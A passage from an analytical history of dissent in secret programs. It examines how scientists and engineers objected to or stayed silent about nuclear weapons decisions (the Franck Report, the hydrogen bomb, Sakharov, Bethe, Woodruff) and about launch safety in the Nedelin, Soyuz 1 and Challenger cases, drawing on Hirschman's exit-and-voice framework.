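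The bombing of Hiroshima made the project's existence public, but the army still tried to control what its scientists said. After the fighting ended, Nichols wrote to Szilard that the limits on disclosure still applied and that "loose talk and speculation" endangered the nation. That autumn, however, scientists from the wartime laboratories went to Washington to lobby against the May–Johnson bill. The War Department supported the bill, but the scientists feared it would leave atomic energy under military control. Congress set the bill aside and in 1946 created a civilian commission.

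Many of the scientists who had failed in July had now helped change a decision. This time they could speak to legislators and reporters, Congress was still undecided, and they had allies who wanted civilian control for their own reasons. But the scientists did not end secrecy, since the same law made data about nuclear weapons secret by default.

### The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

The petition did not reach the president, so the argument over the hydrogen bomb is a better test of whether scientists could prevail when they were heard. In that case, the government had asked for their advice and delivered it to the people who would decide.

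In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to respond with a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members met at the end of October, and all eight advised against it, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They recommended making more nuclear material and improving ordinary atomic bombs instead.

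The members disagreed about how firm the refusal should be. Six thought the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb, because its destructive power had no natural limit and it could become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi also condemned it on ethical grounds, but wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that the United States could respond to a Soviet violation with its atomic bombs.

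Three of the five commissioners sided with the advisers. Strauss, one of the other two, pressed for the bomb, as did Teller and influential members of Congress. The military leadership also supported it. Truman asked the secretaries of state and defense and the commission's chairman for a recommendation, and on January 31, 1950, he announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue. He worried that the Soviet Union would build one whether or not the United States did.

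He had reason to worry, since Soviet scientists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, one of its main designers, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. This does not fully rebut Fermi and Rabi, who wanted to rely on the existing American arsenal if their proposal failed. But it casts doubt on whether better access for scientists would have been enough to stop the bomb.

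The advice deepened a split among scientists, according to Air & Space Forces Association's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962). The article, by an air force historian, also makes a serious case against giving scientists special weight in such decisions. It argues that they often based their advice on political judgments, about which they knew no more than anyone else. The advisers had expertise that Truman lacked when they estimated the bomb's technical chances, but not when they predicted how Moscow would respond. Four years later, Oppenheimer's opponents used the advice against him in his security hearing.

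### Andrei Sakharov

Sakharov's career is a good test of whether being almost irreplaceable in a weapons program is enough to give a scientist influence over its purpose. He had supplied central ideas for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and the government had given him its highest honors.

In July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told a meeting of nuclear scientists that the country would resume bomb tests that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that new tests would mainly benefit the United States and damage the test ban negotiations. At the meal that followed, Khrushchev praised Sakharov as a scientist in front of the other guests but told him to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov went back to work, and in October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb he had helped to design, the largest ever tested.

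A year later Sakharov tried to prevent a test he considered pointless, because the two Soviet weapons centers had designed similar devices and planned to explode both. He believed that fallout from every atmospheric test would eventually kill people. He appealed to Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of the weapons program, and then telephoned Khrushchev, but the second explosion went ahead. He recalled in his memoirs that he put his head on his desk and wept.

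He kept his post after both appeals, apparently because he was valuable to the program. But as the game predicts, being hard to replace gave him no leverage to get his proposals accepted, because Khrushchev valued the tests highly and had little reason to expect him to stop working.

Sakharov may have had more success with a different proposal in 1962. He urged Slavsky to support a ban on all nuclear tests except those underground, which would avoid the long argument about how to detect underground explosions. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed such a treaty in 1963. Western governments had already suggested similar bans, so Sakharov's influence is hard to measure. But this time he was offering the leadership a way to reach an agreement it had its own reasons to want.

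His standing with the authorities changed when he addressed the public. In 1967 he wrote to the leadership in favor of limiting missile defenses and asked to publish an article on the subject, but the leadership refused. The next year he wrote *Reflections on Progress, Peaceful Coexistence, and Intellectual Freedom*, an essay that called for cooperation with the West and an end to censorship. It circulated in typed copies and appeared in the New York Times in July 1968. The authorities then barred him from secret work, although the essay described no weapons.

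Sakharov probably lost his job mainly because his essay reached the public, since he had made some of the same arguments privately and kept his position. However, the essay also criticized the political system more broadly, and by 1968 the program needed him less because other designers had mastered the hydrogen bomb. In 1980 the government exiled him to the closed city of Gorky after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan.

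### Roy Woodruff and the X-ray laser

Woodruff's dispute at Livermore was about technical claims, and a program's leaders should have more reason to listen to that kind of objection. In December 1983, scientists there tested an X-ray laser in an underground explosion. They hoped to focus the energy of a nuclear bomb into a beam that could destroy enemy missiles, as Hoke explains in *Secret Science In Cold War's Aftermath*. The test met its immediate goals, and controversy followed.

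Roy Woodruff was the associate director in charge of Livermore's weapons design, including the laser. He supported the research but thought Teller, a founder of the laboratory, was exaggerating its progress to officials in Washington. Soon after the test, Teller told President Reagan's science adviser that the laser was ready for engineering work. Woodruff drafted a letter to correct him, but Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, refused to let Woodruff send it.

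A year later, Teller wrote to senior officials about a much more powerful design, suggesting that a single device the size of a desk might be able to shoot down all of the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. Woodruff drafted another correction, addressed to the arms control adviser Paul Nitze, and Batzel stopped that letter too. In October 1985 Woodruff resigned as associate director but stayed at the laboratory in a lesser job. His new office was so small and isolated that people called it "Gorky West", after Sakharov's place of exile. He later filed a grievance and became head of the laboratory's work on verifying arms treaties.

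After the dispute became public, the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, reviewed it in 1988. The office confirmed that Woodruff had prepared letters disputing Teller's claims and that Batzel had not let him send them. But it also found that other Livermore officials, including Woodruff, had made optimistic statements about the laser, which never became a usable weapon. Livermore's managers could argue that Teller had not been alone, while Woodruff's supporters could reply that general optimism was very different from Teller's specific promises.

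Woodruff's case complicates the distinction between technical objections and objections to a program's purpose. Batzel needed accurate physics inside the laboratory if the laser was ever to work. But writing to Washington that the laser was much further off might have endangered its funding and embarrassed the laboratory's most famous scientist. Managers may welcome a technical criticism from their staff but suppress the same criticism before it reaches the people who pay for the work.

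### When voice was safe and when it worked

| Case | Audience | Cost to the speaker | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franck Report, 1945 | War Department, through the laboratory director | No clear penalty | Officials considered it and rejected it |
| Szilard petition, 1945 | Colleagues and the president | Groves investigated Szilard; some signers later had clearance trouble | It never reached Truman |
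| Daniels poll, 1945 | Laboratory management | None known | No known change in plans |
| Hydrogen bomb advice, 1949 | Atomic Energy Commission and, through it, the president | Used against Oppenheimer in 1954 | Convinced most commissioners but not Truman |
| Sakharov on tests, 1961–62 | Khrushchev and the responsible minister | A public rebuke | Tests went ahead; possible influence on the 1963 treaty |
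| Sakharov's essay, 1968 | The public, at home and abroad | Loss of secret work | Wide readership; no clear change in weapons policy |
| Woodruff, 1983–85 | Laboratory director and, if allowed, officials in Washington | Loss of his senior position | His letters were blocked |

Officials mostly tolerated objections made through channels they controlled. They became more hostile when an objector organized colleagues or tried to reach someone who could overrule them. Oppenheimer is the main exception. He gave his advice in secret to people who had asked for it, and still suffered for it once his opponents gained power. Even when officials invite a scientist's advice, whether it is safe to give depends on who holds office later.

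Scientists who could object safely could not necessarily change policy. Sakharov could appeal to Khrushchev privately without losing his job, and the Chicago staff could vote in a secret ballot, but neither stopped the plans they opposed. The clearest success was the scientists' campaign for civilian control in 1945–46, when they could speak publicly to legislators who were still undecided. The 1963 treaty may be another, because Sakharov's suggestion helped the leadership do something it already wanted to do. In both cases, the scientists' proposals also served other people's interests.

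These cases count against the strongest form of the thesis, that scientists in secret programs hardly ever object. At Chicago, even junior staff signed a petition they knew the people in charge would dislike. But the cases are poor evidence of how common such objections were, because historians know about them from letters, hearings and memoirs, and most employees left no such records. The cases may also understate how often voice worked, since a physicist who talked her director out of a bad test over lunch may have left no document for historians to find.

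## Patriotism, belief in the work and the reasons people stayed

Most of the people who worked alongside Franck, Sakharov and Woodruff left no record of objecting. The thesis about secret programs attributes part of their silence to patriotism. Hirschman thought loyalty could delay objections but later make them fiercer. He also recognized that people might stay in an organization because its work had become dangerous.

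### Conscious and unconscious loyalty

Hirschman calls a member consciously loyal if she sees that her organization is getting worse but stays. She is unhappy, but she expects that she or somebody else will put things right. An unconsciously loyal member stays because she has not noticed the decline, so she has no reason to object, and her staying does not help the organization recover.

Patriotism can take either form. Hirschman thought the saying "our country, right or wrong" would make no sense if the country were certain to do wrong forever. People who say it expect the country to do right in the end, perhaps with their help. A weapons scientist with this attitude might argue against a policy for years without considering resignation, while a colleague who assumes the government must have good reasons has no objection to raise.

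People who endured or gave up a lot to join a group are often slow to see its faults. In a 1959 experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, some women had to read obscene words aloud to a male experimenter before they could join a discussion group. They later rated a dull discussion more highly than women who had joined easily, presumably because they did not want to think they had embarrassed themselves for nothing. Hirschman accepted this finding but expected that once the faults became too plain to ignore, the members who had gone through the most to get in would have the most reason to correct them, and so would object late but forcefully. An appendix to his book contains a design for an experiment to test this, but no result.

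Hirschman argues that a high penalty for leaving also delays objections, because it removes the threat of resignation. Weapons laboratories are hard to join and hard to leave. A new designer has usually spent years on a doctorate and has to let investigators look into his private life. Sakharov fits the pattern of late but forceful objection. He joined the Soviet program in 1948 and began to oppose tests about ten years later. But he had also learned more about fallout by then, which could explain the change without any psychological effect from a difficult entry.

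### Staying to prevent something worse

A physicist who resigns still has to live with the bomb, so he may decide to stay if he expects the program to get worse without him. Hirschman noticed that the more harm an organization threatens to do, the harder its members may find it to leave, because they feel they have to stay to prevent the worst. He partly defended officials who stay for this reason. When a great power is on a dangerous course, he wrote, the world may need some "spinelessness" among its more enlightened officials, so that a few are still inside when a crisis comes.

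Hirschman took his main example from James Thomson's *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, wanted to explain why so few of the officials who doubted the Vietnam War had resisted it. He thought the government had domesticated them. George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate, and his colleagues regularly invited him to make his case. Ball presumably felt he had fought for what was right, the others felt they had given him a fair hearing, and the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted he had enjoyed it when his own superior called him his "favorite dove".

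Hirschman added that an official dissenter becomes predictable, so others can discount his objections in advance. By accepting the role, he also gives up the threat to resign in protest.

Thomson also described the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most valuable asset was a reputation for getting things done, and he could lose it by fighting too often, so he kept quiet on one issue to have influence on the next. Resigning would have ended even a small chance of doing good, and an American official, unlike a British minister, had no seat in a legislature to return to. The doubters' work could also serve the policy they doubted. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three-quarters of his days on public relations for the war because his superiors thought a doubter would be best at calming other doubters.

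Thomson wrote as a critic of the war who had belonged to the group he described, and he conceded that things might have got worse faster if Ball had left or kept silent. His account is still a problem for the thesis about secret programs, because some of the silent officials were rich and famous men who could easily have afforded to leave. They kept quiet to stay close to power, so people who depend very little on their jobs may also stay silent.

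### Hans Bethe and the hydrogen bomb

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at wartime Los Alamos, at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb but later helped build it. In October 1949, when he was a professor at Cornell, he and Teller visited Oppenheimer to discuss the weapon. Bethe decided then not to take part, as he recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*. Later that month the General Advisory Committee asked him whether the bomb was feasible. He said this was uncertain and volunteered that the country should not build it.

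After Truman's announcement in January 1950, Bethe joined other physicists at a press conference and wrote a critical article for *Scientific American*. The Atomic Energy Commission had some technical passages removed, and the magazine destroyed plates it had already set. *Hans in War and Peace* (Garwin and Gottfried, 2005) quotes his argument that Americans would lose "all our liberties and human values" as well as many lives in a war fought with hydrogen bombs.

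Hans Bethe worked on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in 1950, though he said in a 1972 interview with the American Institute of Physics, *Hans Bethe*, that he had gone there that summer intending to work only on ordinary atomic bombs. New calculations suggested that the existing idea for a hydrogen bomb would fail, and he wanted to help prove it. The Korean War had also just begun, which made him more willing to help the laboratory in general. At the 1954 hearing, he had testified that his main motive was the hope of proving the bomb impossible, since such a proof would have given the United States the greatest security (*Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The laboratory's records would not have distinguished him from the other physicists on the project.

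In the spring of 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that seemed very likely to work. Bethe changed his mind as soon as he learned the details, because he thought Soviet scientists could find it too. He presented the design to the government's advisers that June, and in 1952 he spent about half a year at Los Alamos working on the calculations. According to the 1972 interview, he was still happy whenever a result suggested that the bomb might fail.

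That September he wrote privately to Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, asking him to postpone the first full test, which was due three days before a presidential election. Others also wanted a delay. Bethe later recalled that they hoped to give the next president a say and to try once more for an agreement with the Soviet Union. The test went ahead on schedule.

Bethe wrote a secret history of the project in 1954, later published as Bethe (1982). In it he still called the hydrogen bomb "a calamity", but stressed that he had cooperated as well as he could once the government had decided. He had reason to emphasize his cooperation, because Oppenheimer's hearing was that year and officials were treating a lack of enthusiasm as suspicious. His description of the bomb as a calamity is more convincing because he had no such reason to include it.

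### Testing the argument for staying

Bethe and Thomson's colleagues had different reasons for taking part, but the case for staying inside comes down to five premises:

1. The program will go ahead whether or not I take part.
2. If I leave, I will still have to live with what it produces.
3. If I stay, I will have some influence over it.
4. I will use that influence when it matters.
5. The harm I prevent will be greater than the harm my work does.

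Bethe was probably right that the program would go ahead without him. Truman had made his decision, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable weapon in 1955. But if other physicists could do the work as well as he could, his participation was easier to excuse but also harder to justify, because it did little for American security. Being replaceable also matters less if scientists refuse together. Bethe came closer to this view in 1995, when he called on all scientists to stop working on nuclear weapons and argued that individuals could still influence events "by withholding their skills".

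Someone who leaves still has to live in a world with the weapon. This is a reason to keep caring about the program, but people can do that from outside, as Rotblat did for sixty years.

Bethe's later career is good evidence that staying can bring influence. He joined President Eisenhower's scientific advisory committee in 1957 and chaired a government study of whether a ban on nuclear tests was feasible. In the late 1960s, after a security review, he and Richard Garwin published an analysis of missile defense that became the basic document in the campaign against the planned system. He believed scientists had to know a technical problem intimately to be effective in public policy, and he kept his knowledge current at Los Alamos almost every summer. But the 1963 test ban treaty allowed underground tests, and his friends and collaborators Garwin and Gottfried think it did little to slow the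 arms race. Bethe was also a professor throughout, so his career shows the value of keeping in touch with a weapons program, which is easier to combine with public dissent than working there full-time.

Thomson's trap does the most damage to the promise to use influence when it matters. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an official has a 20 percent chance of stopping a harm of size 10 if he objects today, which is worth 2. Objecting would use up his standing, and he expects a harm of size 20 next year, when the same chance would be worth 4, so he waits. Next year he expects a harm of size 40 the year after, and he waits again. Each decision is reasonable given these numbers, but he never objects. He can escape only by deciding beforehand what would make him speak, or by noticing that his chance of success shrinks as people get used to his silence.

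The last premise is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The person judging it also gets a salary, interesting work and good company if he concludes he should stay. Bethe never seems to have settled it. Garwin and Gottfried write that the hydrogen bomb always tormented him, and quote his remark that he sometimes wished he were "more consistent an idealist".

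So the argument can work for a few people who have real access and know when they would use it, but it is much weaker for a junior designer, who has the same duties every day and nobody powerful to advise.

### Loyal to whom?

Scientists in a weapons program may be loyal to their country, their laboratory, their colleagues or science, and these loyalties can require different things. Bethe testified at Oppenheimer's hearing that giving the government advice it did not want was "an expression of loyalty". Oppenheimer's accusers saw the same advice as a sign that he could not be trusted. Both sides appealed to loyalty to the country, so patriotism alone did not determine whether a scientist should keep quiet.

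Teller's break with Los Alamos shows that a scientist could be loyal to a weapon without being loyal to the laboratory developing it. The laboratory wanted careful calculations followed by the best possible design. Teller wanted to try perhaps a dozen different tests first, which Bethe thought would have meant ten times as much work. Teller was more committed to the hydrogen bomb than most who stayed, so it would be wrong to count his departure as dissent from the weapon.

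Loyalty to colleagues may have done more than any official to quiet the argument over the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos. Bethe remembered strong antagonism between the bomb's supporters and opponents there before the 1951 design. Once the design was accepted, people cooperated eagerly, with a sense of purpose like that of the war years. The design answered only the technical question of whether the bomb would work, but it also removed much of the disagreement about whether to build it. Some opponents, like Bethe, had changed their minds because of what the Soviet Union might do. Others may have found it unpleasant to keep up a moral objection while everyone around them was absorbed in an exciting job.

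Loyalty to science conflicted with secrecy. Debra Rosenthal interviewed staff at Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, for *At the Heart of the Bomb* (1990). LASG's *Working with Secrets*, a page of excerpts chosen by a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, includes one physicist's view that classification was "an abomination from a scientific standpoint". A young designer complained that without outside reviewers people could do very bad work unnoticed. These people were willing to criticize their employers to a visiting author, but at least in these excerpts they complained about secrecy and the quality of the physics and did not question whether the country should have the weapons.

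### Life at Livermore

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson tried to find out how weapons scientists came to feel comfortable with their work. He had campaigned against nuclear weapons before he moved to Livermore in the late 1980s to do fieldwork. He could not observe classified work, so he interviewed laboratory staff and took part in town life. He also studied the protesters against the laboratory. He published the results in *Nuclear Rites* (1996).

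Gusterson found that the scientists had varied political opinions, and some were liberals, but they shared a belief in deterrence. They thought they designed nuclear weapons so that nobody would use them, and many could therefore see the work as a way of preventing war. New designers came to hold this view more firmly as they took part in the laboratory's routines. Gusterson compared nuclear tests to rites of initiation, because a successful test gave a designer standing among his colleagues and confidence that people could control the weapons.

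He thought secrecy also changed the people who practiced it. In the passage LASG reproduces, he argued that the laboratory's rules set its scientists apart as a privileged and rather isolated elite and gave them "a sense of group loyalty". The rules also exposed them to a vague surveillance, and they could come to watch themselves in the same way. He noted that the laboratory enforced the rules unevenly and that scientists interpreted them differently, so this was only a tendency.

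The thesis assumes that secrecy stops people from voicing objections they already have. If Gusterson is right, it needs to change, because secrecy and shared work at Livermore may have made objections less likely to form. That would be closer to Hirschman's unconscious loyalty than to suppressed dissent. But interviews with people who have already joined cannot easily show how much the laboratory changed them. Some may have accepted deterrence long before they arrived, and others may have given an outsider the most respectable reason for doing a job they liked.

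### Was the silence compliance?

People can stay silent for several reasons and look the same from outside. But those reasons should leave different evidence in their private papers and lead to different behavior when speaking becomes safer.

| Explanation | What private papers should contain | What should happen when speaking becomes safer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Reasons for supporting the weapon | Little change |
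| Self-selection | Acceptance of weapons work before applying | Little change among staff, but objections from people who turned the job down |
| Absorption in the problem | Physics and deadlines, with little about the weapon's use | Doubts that begin only after the work ends |
| Fear | Objections, and worries about who might learn of them | A quick rise in objections that match the earlier private ones |
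| Hope of future influence | Objections, and plans to raise them later | Some objections, if they no longer threaten the person's access |

Agreement with the work explains much of why scientists stayed. Even in a secret ballot, few of the Chicago staff ruled out military use of the bomb. Opinions can also change quickly. Fermi supported the hydrogen bomb during the war, opposed it on moral grounds in late 1945, urged work on it again by early 1947 and opposed it in October 1949. If he was silent in 1948, that would not show that he was hiding the objection he expressed a year later.

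Self-selection is more plausible for peacetime laboratories than for the Manhattan Project, where many workers did not know what they were making. A physicist who hated the idea of designing warheads in 1985 would probably never have applied to Livermore. One of Rosenthal's interviewees remembered his doctoral adviser warning that he would be lost to civilization if he went to Los Alamos. Students who took such advice do not appear in any study of the laboratory's staff, so the staff can look more contented than physicists in general even if nobody silenced them.

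Some evidence also supports fear and career dependence as explanations. Another of Rosenthal's interviewees told her, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." Thomson observed that diplomats who reported frankly from China during World War II had later come under attack in Senate committees, and that their successors still held back candid reports about Vietnam because they remembered those attacks. But the Los Alamos interviews do not show how many people there had objections to hold back.

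### Los Alamos and Chicago after Germany's defeat

Germany's surrender on May 8, 1945, removed the reason many scientists had joined the Manhattan Project. Over the next ten weeks, scientists at Chicago produced the Franck Report, a petition and a poll. Those at Los Alamos produced nothing comparable, although the army ran both laboratories under the same laws.

This contrast is evidence against secrecy rules being the main cause of silence. The penalties for disclosure were the same at both sites, so they cannot explain the difference. Compartmentalization should have made Chicago the quieter site, since Oppenheimer had won unusually free technical discussion inside Los Alamos. The rules may still have reduced dissent everywhere, but something else made Chicago much more vocal.

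Workload is a strong candidate for why scientists stayed at Los Alamos. Chicago had done most of its part by 1945, but Los Alamos still had to make the plutonium bomb work, and Bethe recalled that a fission bomb had turned out to be far harder to develop than anyone expected. Plutonium released so many stray neutrons that the gun design planned for uranium would have failed, so the laboratory had to learn to crush a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives, and it did not test the result until July 16. Robert Wilson, who led a physics division there, later said that he could not understand why he had not stopped to reconsider when Germany was defeated, and that the idea of leaving had not come up. Richard Feynman also regretted that he had never reconsidered his reason for joining once Germany was beaten. Both men spoke decades later, but they recalled having no doubts at the time, which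 supports the view that absorption in the work, rather than fear, kept them there.

Leaders also responded to dissent differently. Arthur Compton forwarded the Franck Report to Washington even though he disagreed with parts of it. At Los Alamos, Teller blamed Oppenheimer for his own decision not to circulate Szilard's petition. Some months before the German surrender, Wilson had called a meeting about what the bomb would mean for civilization. Oppenheimer tried to discourage him but attended, and persuaded him that the world needed to know about the weapon before it could build a lasting peace. A scientist who accepted this argument had a reason to finish the bomb quickly, and stayed silent afterwards out of conviction.

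The two laboratories also differed in their people and surroundings. Chicago had Szilard, who organized persistently, and Franck, who had joined on the condition that he would be heard on the bomb's use. Its scientists worked in a large city, while those at Los Alamos lived together behind a fence. With only two laboratories and so many differences between them, nobody can calculate how much each difference mattered.

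Within weeks of the Japanese surrender, scientists at Los Alamos had formed an association to campaign for international control of atomic energy. Bethe recalled that local groups there and at Chicago came before the national federation that scientists founded in Washington that fall. The same staff who had been quiet in June were now organizing, so they can hardly have lacked interest in politics. But by then the deadline had passed, the bomb was no longer secret and thousands of people had died in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Any of these could have prompted them to organize, so the timing does not show whether their workload had kept them quiet.

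### How much evidence exists

Letters and diaries from the time would be the best way to tell suppressed dissent from agreement, because people's memories change once they know how events turned out. But secrecy makes these records rare. A weapons designer who wrote down his objections to a classified project might have broken the law, and a careful one would have left no record. Historians should therefore expect to find no diary whether he was content with the work or afraid to object.

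Statements by retired scientists are more common but harder to interpret. If many designers criticized a weapon as soon as they retired, they may have been afraid to speak earlier, or they may have thought about it properly for the first time. Bethe's 1995 appeal is a poor example of suppressed dissent, since he had published a moral objection to the hydrogen bomb 45 years earlier.

Repeated anonymous surveys would help most, especially if they compared staff with high and low career dependence, and secret work with similar open work. The interviews by Gusterson and Rosenthal were not designed to measure how many people held back an objection. The closest to a direct measurement is still the Chicago ballot of July 1945, in which 150 people at a laboratory with unusually talkative staff answered a single question about the atomic bomb.

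## Secret and open space programs compared

Comparing the Soviet and American space programs gives a rough test of how much secrecy explains this silence. The Soviet Union built its missiles and spacecraft in institutions that the public hardly knew existed. NASA, the American civilian space agency, launched astronauts on live television and kept most of its technical records unclassified. If secrecy were the main cause of silence, Soviet engineers should have hidden their doubts about a faulty rocket much more often than American engineers did. The test covers only technical objections, because the people in these cases wanted the rocket to fly and disagreed about whether it was ready. Program leaders need to hear such objections, so silence about them is more puzzling than silence about a weapon's purpose.

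### The closed design bureaus

Soviet design bureaus, each led by a chief designer, took missiles and spacecraft from the first drawings to flight tests. Officials gave the bureaus names that revealed little. For example, the bureau that built the first crewed spacecraft became the Central Design Bureau of Experimental Machine Building, according to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*. Sergei Korolev had run it in its various forms since 1946, but the Soviet press named him as its chief designer only after his death in January 1966.

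The Military-Industrial Commission managed the Soviet defense industry, and a Communist Party secretary, Dmitri Ustinov, oversaw the space program. For each crewed flight, a separate State Commission of officers, officials and designers met to approve the launch. An engineer could object at several meetings, but everyone there worked for the state, and if he lost the argument, he could not lawfully take it to a newspaper.

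### The Nedelin disaster

In 1960 a bureau under Mikhail Yangel was developing the R-16, an intercontinental missile. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted to launch it before November 7, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. According to *Nedelin Disaster*, Yangel reluctantly agreed to deliver the first missile in September, although many technical problems remained. The flight control system was still giving trouble when the missile reached the launch pad at Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, on October 21.

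Crews fueled the missile two days later. Nonessential staff should have left by then, but Nedelin and Yangel ignored the rule, and about 150 others also stayed, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*. On the evening of October 24, while people were still working around the missile, an electrical fault started the second-stage engine, which burst the fuel tanks below it. A state commission in 1994 counted 78 dead, including Nedelin, though other estimates range from 54 to 300. Yangel survived because he had gone behind a bunker to smoke.

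Yangel's reluctance about the delivery date is the clearest sign of disagreement, but he gave way. It is hard to establish whether anyone else objected, because many possible witnesses died on the pad and the survivors could not speak publicly for decades. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* says Nedelin caused the accident, while *The Russian R-16 Nedelin Disaster* (Abiin, Maricle-Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) puts more weight on a safety system distorted by cultural and political values. On either view, rank made objecting difficult, since a lieutenant who wanted to enforce the evacuation rule would have had to send away the marshal in command.

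The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the other victims' families to give the same explanation. An Italian news agency reported a rocket explosion that December, and Khrushchev mentioned the disaster in memoirs published in the United States in 1970, as Encyclopedia Astronautica notes. Soviet readers got the first official account in April 1989, more than 28 years after the explosion.

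People inside the program knew much sooner. After a Soyuz launch attempt failed in December 1966, Arkady Ostashev, whose brother had died in the Nedelin disaster, proposed draining dangerous propellant from the spacecraft on the pad. RussianSpaceWeb reports that two other officials wanted to leave it in to save time. Ostashev remembered the lesson of the disaster despite the secrecy, but his colleagues were again arguing about the schedule.

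### Soyuz 1

The Soviet Union hoped its Soyuz spacecraft would help it catch up with NASA. Vasily Mishin, who took over Korolev's bureau, planned to launch the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov alone and send up three more men in a second Soyuz the next day. The two craft would dock, and two of the three men would climb across to Komarov's.

Three automated test flights had gone badly. One spacecraft could not orient itself for reentry and was lost, and another launch ended in an explosion that wrecked the pad. Recovery crews found the third craft at the bottom of a lake with a hole in its heat shield. But no Soviet cosmonaut had flown for two years, while American astronauts had completed ten Gemini missions. A flight in late April 1967 would also come just before May Day, in the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary.

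Mishin asked the organizations responsible for each system whether to fly another uncrewed test. Most of their designers and engineers recommended sending cosmonauts. Ivan Prudnikov, a department chief in the bureau, objected that the new heat shield needed more testing. Two generals, Aleksandr Mrykin and Anatoly Kirillov, also objected to the launch at different stages. The Space Review reports that all three were outvoted. Kirillov was not a habitual critic, since he had been one of the officials who wanted to save time on the pad in December.

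A stronger sign of suppressed doubt comes from Nikolai Kamanin, the air force general in charge of cosmonaut training. On March 25 he told the Military-Industrial Commission that he and his colleagues had "full confidence that the flight will be successful". On April 14 technical leaders reported at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft, and RussianSpaceWeb's *Preparing Soyuz-1 mission* counts 29 open issues with Komarov's alone. According to The Space Review, Kamanin wrote in his diary the next day that he was "not fully confident" but saw no grounds weighty enough to object to the launch.

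Kamanin's diary is the kind of private record that historians of the weapons laboratories usually lack. It records a doubt he had not expressed in March, though he may have formed it only after hearing about the anomalies. It also shows that he said nothing because he had only a feeling that things would go wrong, and he thought an objection required a specific fault.

Soyuz 1 took off on April 23. One of its two solar panels failed to open, and the sensors for orienting the craft did not work. Mishin canceled the second launch. While the controllers struggled, the state news agency reported that the flight program was going well. Komarov managed to bring the craft out of orbit, but the main parachute stuck in its container and the reserve tangled with a smaller parachute that was still attached. The capsule hit the ground at about 144 kilometers an hour, killing him.

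None of the three known dissenters had suspected the parachutes, and at least four drop tests had not revealed the fault. The second spacecraft had the same defect, so if Komarov's solar panel had opened and the mission had gone ahead, all four men would probably have died. A vote for another automated flight might have saved Komarov, but nobody in the meetings had cited the parachutes as a reason for one.

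Komarov's death was public within a day, and Time covered it in *Death of a Cosmonaut*. The Soviet press said his parachute lines had twisted. By June, investigators had found that the parachute had stuck in its container, but most of the details stayed secret for decades. Engineers also passed around an unofficial explanation, that workers had cured the heat shield in an oven without covering the parachute containers, which left their insides rough and sticky. The engineer Boris Chertok published this version in the 1990s, and some factory workers disputed it. The Space Review suggests that fear of losing jobs helped keep it out of the official findings. The parachute designer Fedor Tkachev was fired, although the unofficial version would have cleared his organization.

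### Which warnings historians dispute

More dramatic stories about Soyuz 1, if true, would support the idea that the state silenced people who knew the craft was doomed. In the book *Starman*, Yuri Gagarin, Komarov's backup, sends a memo calling for a postponement, and officials demote, dismiss or exile everyone who reads it. Komarov flies to save Gagarin's life and curses his superiors as he falls. Wolchover (2011), in *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors*, reports that the book's new claims rest on one former KGB officer, Venyamin Russayev, whose identity and account nobody had verified. The widely repeated count of 203 reported faults also comes from him.

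Some of these claims conflict with the records. According to RFE/RL, the historian Asif Siddiqi found that the Soviet premier never spoke to Komarov in orbit, although *Starman* describes a tearful call. Ground stations could not have heard Komarov's last moments as the story describes, because the antenna he needed was in the lines of the parachute that never opened. Smithsonian magazine's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* also casts doubt on the claim that Ustinov had to threaten Komarov into flying. Mishin's notes suggest that Komarov pressed for crewed flights, and Chertok noticed that Gagarin was impatient for them too.

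The well-documented objections are those of Prudnikov, Mrykin and Kirillov, along with Kamanin's private unease. Senior people disagreed openly in secret meetings and were outvoted, which is a less extreme form of pressure than *Starman* describes.

### Challenger and the O-rings

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, which were built by Morton Thiokol. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between booster segments. Ignition pushed the metal parts of the joint slightly apart, so the first ring had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. NASA had known since December 1982 that the second ring was not a dependable backup and that a failed joint could destroy the shuttle.

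Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, became worried after a flight in January 1985, when the rings were at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), colder than on any earlier launch. In the recovered boosters he found grease as black as coal between the rings, which meant gas had got past the first ring. That July, after a later flight damaged both rings in another joint, NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, formally barred further launches until the problem was dealt with. He then waived the restriction for six flights in a row. The higher-level officials who approved the launches did not know about the restriction.

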